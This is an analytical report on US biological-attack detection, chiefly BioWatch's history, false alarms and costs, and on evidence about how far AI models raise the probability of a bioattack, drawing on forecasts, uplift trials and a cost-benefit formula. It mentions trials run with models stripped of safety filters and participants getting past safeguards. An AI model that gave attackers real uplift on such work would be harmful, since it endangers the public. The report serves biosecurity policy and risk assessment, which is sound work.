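# How AI-lowered barriers to bioweapons change the value of detecting biological attacks

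## What does biological attack detection consist of, and what has it found so far?

Biological attack detection means monitoring air, sick people, sewage and other sources for signs that someone has deliberately released a disease-causing organism or a toxin. It is part of biosurveillance, which also covers natural outbreaks, and most of its tools serve both purposes. A release into the air can happen without an explosion or visible cloud, and people who breathe in an agent may feel well for days before they fall ill. The aim is to detect the release early enough for health officials to hand out antibiotics or vaccines in that interval, which can prevent much of the illness.

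Deliberate biological attacks are very rare. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed 5, and that attack shaped the present US detection system. The government has since paid for detection because it considers a far larger attack possible, though unlikely in any one year. AI models may make an attack more likely by helping people without specialist training make biological weapons. If so, detection may be worth more, or its value may change in other ways.

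### The kinds of detection

An air sampler draws air through a filter that traps particles. Technicians take the filter to a laboratory and test it for the genetic material of a short list of organisms. In the American system, a result arrives between 10 and 36 hours after the release, so a warning can come before anyone has symptoms. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed air sampling at the request of Congress. *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) explained that the method helps only if the attack is a large airborne release in a city with samplers, a sampler lies in the path of the release, and the organism is on the list. The filters would not detect contaminated food or an infected person arriving by train.

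Alert clinicians and hospital laboratories are the oldest form of detection, and the one that has detected real attacks. In the 2001 anthrax attacks, a physician in Florida suspected the disease in the first patient, and laboratories confirmed it. Clinicians and laboratories test samples from patients, such as blood, spinal fluid or swabs. A test may take hours or a few days, but it can begin only after someone is ill enough to seek care and sees a doctor who thinks of an unusual cause. Early symptoms of the diseases an attack might cause often look like influenza, so recognition can lag by days or weeks.

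This route works no matter how people caught the disease. The National Academies called it broader and more flexible than air sampling, though they found too little data to measure its overall cost or effectiveness. It can also detect an outbreak without revealing that someone caused it on purpose. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials noticed the outbreak quickly but learned only about a year later that it was deliberate.

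Syndromic surveillance means monitoring symptoms, clinic visits or medicine sales for unusual rises before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. It uses ordinary records, such as the reasons people give for coming to an emergency department. Software can compare each day's figures with the usual pattern, so a signal can appear within a day or so of the visits. However, this method cannot detect an attack until people fall ill. A few dozen cases of fever are easy to miss in a normal winter, and a rise in fever does not identify the organism causing it.

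Wastewater testing looks for genetic material that infected people shed into sewers, usually in a sample that a treatment plant collects over a day. One sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor. Results often take several days because of transport and laboratory work. The method misses households without a sewer connection and infections that put little material into the sewer, and a positive result can show which district is affected but not who is ill. Traveller testing applies similar laboratory methods to nasal swabs from volunteers at airports and to wastewater from arriving aircraft, and its results also tend to take days. It is suited to detecting an infection that is spreading abroad but is not yet established at home, and would help little after a release inside the country.

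Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for named organisms. It is the main route to pathogen-agnostic surveillance, which can detect a threat without knowing in advance which organism to look for. A hospital laboratory that prioritizes one patient's sample can have an answer in a day or two, while routine batches of wastewater may take a week or more. In sewage or city air, the organism of interest may make up a tiny share of the material, so a laboratory has to read an enormous amount to find it. Analysts must then decide whether an unfamiliar sequence means anything. The cost and performance of sequencing networks matter most if AI changes the kind of attack as well as the number of attacks.

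### BioWatch and its alarms

Of the detection methods, air sampling has been used by far the longest specifically to defend against attack. The US programme BioWatch has sampled city air for selected biological agents since 2003. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adapted equipment already in use for other air monitoring and had collectors running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement. It added ten more areas in 2005. The National Academies later concluded that the rushed launch had left too little time for testing.

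The routine has changed little since. About 600 collectors, most of them outdoors, pull air through filters. Once a day technicians take the filters to public health laboratories, which test them using the polymerase chain reaction, a technique that copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to measure. If the first round of tests suggests a targeted agent, a second round looks for other stretches of that agent's DNA. If both rounds are positive, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result, meaning that the filter holds genetic material matching a targeted agent.

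Published estimates of how long BioWatch takes to detect an agent differ mainly in when they start counting. *Biosurveillance* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives 12 to 36 hours, including up to 24 hours of air sampling, up to 4 for transport and up to 8 in the laboratory. *The BioWatch System*, a chapter of a National Academies review, gives 10 to 34 hours. The current DHS fact sheet, *BioWatch*, gives 8 to 12 hours, but counts from when a technician collects the filter. Adding 24 hours of sampling brings the upper end to 36 hours.

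An Actionable Result does not by itself prove that an attack has happened, that the organism was alive, or that anyone breathed it in. Officials then hold conference calls, check how many filters tested positive and where, ask hospitals about unusual illness, and ask the police and intelligence agencies about threats. The National Academies considered the term misleading because officials can seldom act on the result alone. They also warned that a mass response is hard to reverse once under way and could damage public confidence if the alarm proved false.

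By October 2009, when the National Academies delivered their review to DHS, the system had produced dozens of Actionable Results, and investigators had tied none of them to terrorism or human illness. GAO's count, the most detailed official one, is 149 Actionable Results through the end of 2014.

| Year | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
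| Actionable Results | 8 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 31 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 149 had any link to an attack or to a threat to public health, but officials and outside scientists have argued about whether to call them false. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reported that DHS officials maintained the system had detected something real in the environment, even if it was harmless. The National Academies' review accepted that the laboratories had read the filters correctly, but still classed every Actionable Result up to then as a false positive because each had signalled a possible attack when there was none. GAO's later findings weaken even DHS's narrower defence. Most of the 149 came from tests for the bacterium that causes tularemia, and scientists traced these to a harmless relative that lives in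 the environment and that nobody had had reason to survey before BioWatch. The distinction hardly matters to a city official deciding whether to open the medicine stockpile, so a false alarm here means any alarm raised when no attack has happened, including a correct reading of a harmless natural organism.

The zeros at the end of the table follow several changes to the tests. In 2011 and 2012 DHS adopted a stricter criterion for a positive result, introduced new screening tests and added a test that distinguishes the harmful tularemia bacterium from its relatives. It had already dropped the tests for another agent in 2008, removing another source of alarms. GAO found the decline consistent with these changes but did not firmly attribute it to them, because the yearly numbers had varied widely before without explanation. The problem could return as microbes evolve and new relatives turn up,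 so the tests need continual adjustment.

Two decades without an attack have produced good evidence about BioWatch's false alarms but no direct evidence about whether it would catch a real attack. DHS officials told GAO that it could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that the department had never specified what performance this would require, and had never combined its test results with its computer simulations to check. Testers cannot release a live agent over a city, so they worked in chambers and with harmless substitutes. DHS now reports that defence institutions and national laboratories have independently validated the system as highly sensitive and specific. That may well be true of the collectors and the laboratory tests, but whether the network would detect a release also depends on the wind, the site of the release and the spacing of the samplers.

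### Costs, replacements and the position in 2026

The National Academies estimated the direct cost of continuing BioWatch at $80 million a year over ten years, and the cost of DHS's planned automated replacement at $200 million a year. BioWatch's budget has stayed close to the first estimate. It was nearly $87 million in 2015 and is about $89 million now, a decrease after inflation. These figures exclude some of the time and space that states and cities contributed without repayment.

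DHS never deployed the automated system, Generation 3, which was meant to collect air, analyse it and send the result to officials within six hours. DHS tested two candidates in 2010 and 2011, and one dropped out after failing to meet requirements. In April 2014 the department cancelled the purchase because it interpreted an outside analysis as showing that the advantages did not justify the cost of switching. GAO also doubted the benefit, because the number of lives a faster result saves depends on how fast officials act and medicines arrive, which DHS largely does not control. A more modest plan to upgrade BioWatch with existing technology ended in September 2018, when DHS concluded that no available option was cost-effective.

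The next attempt was Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21. It combined sensors that monitor the air continuously with anomaly detection software, which learns the normal background and flags departures from it. Suspicious samples would still go to a laboratory. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that DHS had quietly installed the first device and hoped to install as many as 9,000 and retire BioWatch within a couple of years. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reported that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give off a signal in the same range as a threat agent, and that it was too early to know whether the software would fix the resulting false alarms. A bipartisan commission judged BioWatch a failure and its would-be successors failed or failing, according to Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends*. DHS's management chief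 eventually ordered a halt to BD21 pending an assessment of its capabilities, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. DHS itself has concluded that none of these efforts over twenty years matched the existing system's performance at the same cost or less.

BioWatch therefore still collects filters daily. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* describes a network of more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states, covering roughly a third of the US population, and offers $35 million for local field and laboratory work. The 2026 appropriations act broke up the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and BioWatch is now part of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists an $84 million "Biological Support Program" among the transfers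 to FEMA, and this probably includes most of BioWatch's funding. The administration's 2027 budget request, written before the 2026 act passed, would keep BioWatch but move it to DHS's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency.

### Why a good alarm can be wrong every time

BioWatch's record is easier to understand by comparison with a car alarm. The alarm's sensitivity is the share of real break-ins that set it off. Its false-alarm rate is how often it sounds when nobody has touched the car. The prior probability, or prior, is how likely a break-in is on a given night, judged before any alarm sounds. Suppose a street has 100 cars, and each car's alarm detects 95 of every 100 break-ins and sounds falsely one night in 100. If thieves break into one car a year, residents will hear about 365 false alarms a year and, most years, one real one. False alarms outnumber real ones because break-ins are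 rare and there are many cars and nights, not because the alarms are especially bad. In ASIS International's *The State of Bioterrorism Surveillance* (2013), the physician Arthur Kellermann made the same comparison for BioWatch and said of an alarm that sounds every night, "after two to three weeks, you just ignore it."

BioWatch laboratories test about 235,000 filter samples a year. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, which would be excellent for most medical tests, would produce about 24 false alarms a year. The actual average from 2007 to 2010 was between 22 and 23. DHS can reduce that number by raising the signal level that triggers an alarm, which is roughly what its stricter 2011 criterion did. Raising this threshold usually makes the system less sensitive, because a faint trace of a real agent may then fall below it.

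Adjusting the equipment cannot give DHS a better estimate of the prior, which for biological attacks is the attack probability (p), the chance that an attack of the kind in question happens in a given year. This has always been the least well-supported number in the case for BioWatch. The National Academies found considerable uncertainty about both the likelihood and the size of an attack, and in 2008 they had criticised how DHS's own risk assessment estimated the likelihood. As long as everyone agreed that the probability was very low, DHS could run the programme without a more precise estimate.

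AI may soon make biological attacks more likely. That alone would not make BioWatch or any other detection method work better, but it would give people more reason to pay for detection and to watch for attacks, just as weekly break-ins on a street give car owners more reason to pay for alarms and neighbours more reason to look out of the window.

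## How much has AI raised the probability of a biological attack?

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure the effect of AI by counting them. Even if AI had tripled the yearly probability, most years would still pass without one. Researchers have instead asked experts for forecasts and tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. Most of their studies concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results suggest AI has probably made an attack somewhat more likely, but nobody has established by how much. The most quoted figures are also for epidemics, whereas sensors for airborne anthrax are meant to detect attacks with a disease that hardly ever spreads from person to person.

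### The factors behind the probability

Attack probability depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what share of them try in a given year, and what share of the attempts succeed. Multiplying these gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. When that number is far below one, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one attack:

p ≈ people who want to attack × share who try in a year × share of attempts that succeed

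Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in the world want to start an epidemic, that 1 in 100 of them tries in a given year, and that 1 attempt in 5,000 succeeds. There would then be ten attempts a year and a 0.2% yearly probability of a successful attack. Doubling any of these factors would double the probability to 0.4%.

AI most directly affects the share of attempts that succeed, because a language model can explain methods, help with planning and suggest why an experiment failed. It could also raise the share of people wanting to attack who actually try, if some who would once have given up come to believe they can succeed. There is less reason to expect AI to change how many people want to attack, and the main studies have not tried to measure that. They measure AI uplift, which is how much access to AI improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with having only other resources.

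The effect of uplift on attack probability depends on who receives it. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) models attacks in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, divides potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many the authorities would stop, and how many would try in a given year. Assuming that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, he puts the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

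Righetti next supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of the science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. The number of people able to make such a virus then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the graduates become twice as likely to try. The yearly probability rises to 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%). This is only about a sevenfold increase, although the number of capable people grows elevenfold, because Righetti considered the newcomers much less likely to try than people with doctorates in biology. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures; their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

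The estimates of motive are the hardest to check. Righetti assumed that about 0.3 in every million laboratory biologists would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year, and there are far too few known cases to confirm or refute that number. He was also estimating what would happen if AI gave graduates that much help. Researchers can test more directly whether it does.

### What experts expected in 2025

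The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters chosen for their strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 0.3% probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

Participants then considered thirteen things that AI might become able to do by early 2026, and estimated the risk in each case. One was matching the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments and how to fix it. The median expert thought that this would go with a yearly risk of 1.5%, five times the starting figure, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers. (The median expert also thought that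 safeguards could remove most of the increase from another such capability.)

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025.

The experts' estimate of 1.5% is probably higher than the risk they would give now. They were asked about a capability that most of them thought was at least five years away, and they may have been imagining other advances arriving with it. A model passed the test early and without those advances, so the result was weaker evidence of danger than they had supposed. A later survey by the same institute supports this reading. Some months after the o3 result, a different panel of 77 people put the risk of a similar event in 2028 at 0.3% again. The two panels are not strictly comparable,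 but the second figure should have been much higher if forecasters had treated the test as the first group expected to.

Neither figure is backed by a track record. Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, but a decade of experience couldn't show whether a forecast of 0.3% a year was several times too high or too low. Forecasters' beliefs about AI's effect on laboratory work are easier to check, and the second survey did that.

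### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects biology, ran a randomised trial of novices in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

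The tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a harmless virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant belonged to.

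The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices complete all three tasks.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, though. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

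The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed some of them. In the group with language models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and they took about six days less. Participants with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. On this evidence, mid-2025 models may have made novices anywhere from slightly worse to more than twice as good at such a task, but are unlikely to have made them five times as good.

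As the weeks went by, participants who had language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, probably because a video shows how to hold and handle things. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

An attack would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole process. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, might have some training, and would now have better AI models. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

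Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would help, but it would be slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and noted that it had needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. That cost is not exceptional, since METR puts one of the leading written tests of AI in biology at $2.9 million. The delay is the larger problem, because the models Active Site tested were already out of date by the time it published its results in February 2026.

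### How the trial changed the forecasts

For its second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before anyone had seen them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that most of them overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much the models would help.

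| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could be due to chance.

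Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. They estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The respondents had disagreed widely at the start, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%, and that disagreement also affects decisions about detection.

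Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk if a later trial, with newer models, found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Respondents therefore expected the risk to roughly double if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. That is reasonable if novices are only one source of risk, and if an attacker who can do the laboratory work still has to obtain materials, avoid the police and carry out a release. If half of all novices succeeded at the core tasks, the median estimate was 1.3%.

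After seeing the results, respondents did not expect such a jump soon. They predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But earlier forecasts of this kind had underestimated AI's performance on the written virology test and overestimated its effect in the laboratory trial, so it isn't obvious whether the new ones are too low or too high.

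### Why novices did better on screen than at the bench

Tests that take place entirely on a computer show much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants answered about 5% correctly without language models and more than 17% with them. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio; their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

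This study was smaller than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background did the written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the longer computer tasks, usually one each. Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models are unlikely to explain why one found a large gain and the other did not. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, recommends asking of any AI safety test what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues showed that AI helps novices answer hard questions, but not that it helps them make anything. They called the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

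Two of their other findings help explain the gap. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were either failing to get the models' best answers or overruling good ones. Language models also gave no advantage on a virology design task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, much of AI's help to novices is in finding the right information, which is only a small part of laboratory work.

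The study is also evidence about whether real attackers would get such help, because the models its participants used had safeguards. About 90% of the participants with access to language models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the Active Site trial in November 2026, found that the novices also did poorly because the models were often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one part of the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before doing anything by hand. A computer can solve this problem, so language models should have been good at it.

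Using the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out that only 29 people in the language-model group had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of them, or 41%, completed the assembly. In the original analysis, 56 people appeared to have chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. That higher count implied a success rate of 21%, which made manual work look like the main obstacle.

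The 41% figure is probably at the upper end of what hands-on skill alone would have allowed, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Nobody can know how the others would have done with those pieces. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to carry it out, so inexperience mattered as well as poor advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, which are the kind novices write. This is good evidence that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift than the original, at least in the planning and choosing parts of the work. It does not show how much more, because the researchers checked the newer models' advice but did not give it to novices in a laboratory.

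### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics about AI-assisted bioweapons base much of their case on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is a standard source for this view. A language model is trained mainly on what people have written, so it can provide a recipe without the experience needed to make it work. A novice may not notice that a culture looks unhealthy or think to mention it to the model, and may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Knowledge is also spread across a laboratory's staff, with different people knowing different parts of a procedure. On this view, written tests exaggerate the danger because they leave out the hardest part, and the Active Site result is unsurprising.

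SecureBio's scientists replied in October 2026. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years by their estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to causing harm do not require it. As evidence that basic skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer organisms.

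The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half the novices managed it without any AI, which fits SecureBio's account. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks after eight weeks in a laboratory with everything they needed, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that inexperience hardly matters. The student examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because most students have teachers and colleagues to correct them, and a secret attacker would not.

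SecureBio's argument also complicates estimates of attack probability. If many thousands of people already have the skills for the simplest kinds of attack, then attacks must be rare mostly because few people want to attack or try to. AI would then add to a large pool of capable people who almost never attack, and the increase in risk would depend on whether the people it adds are more dangerous than those already there. If skill is instead the main barrier, fewer people can attack today, but each improvement in AI could make a larger proportional difference. Evidence on laboratory skill cannot settle which is closer to the truth without better evidence about motive.

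AI may eventually supply some of the expert judgement too, though its record so far is mixed. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the biology company Gamow Labs gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The scores may understate their ability, because a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's would lose marks. These were also research problems, and someone copying a known procedure would face fewer open choices.

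### Company and government assessments in 2026

AI companies test their models for biological risks before releasing them and publish results in reports called system cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a test with biologists with doctorates. On written planning tasks, those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. The size of the gain matters because trained biologists are closer than novices to being able to make a weapon, and in Righetti's model they are also several times more likely to try. But like the study by Zhang and colleagues, the test measured only what people wrote down.

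Companies have given such warnings for some time. Righetti quotes a 2025 OpenAI statement that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That year, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation, partly because of the company's own trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies, which often had only eight to ten participants, were too small to support precise estimates. A company can reasonably add safeguards on such evidence, since waiting for certainty could be dangerous, but the evidence is much less useful to a government trying to estimate the yearly probability of an attack.

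Independent testers have found that AI's progress in biology is uneven. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that they had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes) from start to finish. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that AI agents could often begin to use specialist biology software, which normally requires training, but not reliably.

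Intelligence agencies may know more about intentions, which none of these tests address. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included AI among the main threats to the country (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). He warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). The warning is serious, and he has access to secret information, but it concerns what AI could do, and nobody can convert it into a yearly probability.

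### Why these figures do not fit an anthrax sensor

Forecasts of about 0.2% or 0.3% a year are the nearest thing to a published consensus, but they can't be used as the attack probability for BioWatch because they are for a different event.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Starting estimate, per year | Estimate with stronger AI, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median of 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matched a top virology team on a written test |
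| Parry and colleagues, median of forecasters and experts | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 killing at least 100,000 or costing $1 trillion | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7% if a new trial found fivefold uplift |
| Righetti, own estimate | Epidemic started deliberately by an individual or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% if AI greatly helped science graduates make viruses and plan attacks |

Parry and colleagues state in a footnote that "human-caused" covers both deliberate releases and laboratory leaks. The probability of a deliberate epidemic must therefore be lower than the total, but respondents did not estimate the two parts separately. This also makes it hard to tell how much AI might change the deliberate part. If half of the 0.3% came from accidents and AI did not affect them, a rise in the total to 0.7% would mean that the risk of a deliberate epidemic had risen from 0.15% to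 0.55%. That risk would be nearly four times as high, while the total would have little more than doubled. In practice, AI might also cause more accidents by encouraging inexperienced people to attempt risky work.

All three estimates also concern epidemics. An anthrax release could make thousands of people ill in one city without starting an epidemic, and it would count only if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Every figure in the table could therefore exclude an attack with 10,000 casualties, which DHS considers enough for BioWatch to detect, so the probability relevant to BioWatch might be higher than the forecasts. It might also be higher because an anthrax attack does its damage without having to spread, whereas Righetti assumes that four out of five attacks with a virus would fail to become epidemics.

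Other differences point towards a lower number. As the institute summarises them, the survey questions don't specify a location, while BioWatch can detect only certain airborne releases, and only in US cities that have samplers.

One cannot simply multiply a current estimate for anthrax by the increase that forecasters expect for epidemics. Active Site tested skills needed to make a virus. Making and releasing a bacterial agent presents different problems, and AI might help more or less with those. Righetti states that anthrax needs its own analysis. A forecast suited to BioWatch would estimate the probability of a deliberate airborne release in an American city, at a scale the samplers could detect, and would separately estimate how much AI had changed that probability.

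## At what attack probability does a detector pay for itself?

A detection system costs about the same every year whether or not anyone attacks. It provides a benefit only if an attack happens, the system catches it, and the earlier warning saves people. Its value is therefore an average over many possible years, nearly all without an attack. AI may have changed the probability of an attack, but whether the system is worth its cost also depends on how well it works, how much harm an earlier response avoids, and how much people would spend to avoid that harm.

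### The value formula

The average value of a detector in one year is:

yearly value = p × q × preventable loss − running cost − (false alarms × cost of each)

Here p is the attack probability. The chain probability, q, is the chance that the system covers an attack, detects it and leads officials to act in time, if one happens. The preventable loss is the harm, in lives or money, that officials would avoid by responding earlier than they would without the detector. It is smaller than the total harm because some people will fall ill however early the warning comes, and because doctors would eventually discover the attack anyway.

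Multiplying the three gives the expected benefit. For example, a 1% yearly chance of avoiding a $1 billion loss is worth $10 million a year on average.

The break-even probability, p*, is the attack probability at which the expected benefit equals the cost. Setting the yearly value to zero and solving for p gives:

p* = (running cost + false alarms × cost of each) ÷ (q × preventable loss)

If p is above p*, the system is worth its cost on average. Halving either q or the preventable loss doubles p*. The expected benefit grows in proportion to p, but a rise in p changes the decision to run the system only if it moves p from below p* to above it.

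### The steps from a release to lives saved

The chain probability is hard to estimate because many steps must all succeed. *BioWatch and Enhanced National Biosurveillance Resources* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2011), the cost-benefit chapter of the National Academies' review, lists ten.

| Step needed for BioWatch to save lives | The committee's view of its likelihood |
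|---|---|
| Someone makes a large airborne release | Uncertain |
| It happens in a city with BioWatch | Uncertain |
| BioWatch tests for that agent | Uncertain |
| The agent can still infect people | Depends on the agent and the release |
| The cloud reaches a sampler | Depends on the size and place of the release, the samplers and the weather |
| The laboratory gets a positive result | Likely, with a question mark |
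| Officials recognise the result as an attack | Generally uncertain; varies by city |
| An effective treatment exists | Depends on the agent |
| Officials decide to start treatment | Depends on the agent and what else they know |
| Treatment reaches people in time | Depends on the agent, the delay and the capacity to hand out medicine |

The laboratory test was the only step the committee called likely. It is also the only step that BioWatch's many false alarms have thoroughly exercised. The committee had no access to official estimates for the first three steps.

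AI that helps attackers acts mainly on the first and fourth steps, since a more capable attacker is more likely to make a release that harms people. Both steps belong in p, because attack forecasts are meant to cover only releases that infect people. Such AI might also influence which agent an attacker uses, but it does not affect the location of the samplers, the weather, the quality of the laboratory, officials' willingness to act or the speed of antibiotic delivery. If q is 0.1, the system provides no benefit in nine attacks out of ten, even if attacks become five times as likely.

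The chances of failure at each step also compound. Eight of the steps count toward q, and the other two belong in p. If each of the eight had a 90% chance of going right, given that the earlier ones had, q would be 43%. At 75% each, q would be 10%.

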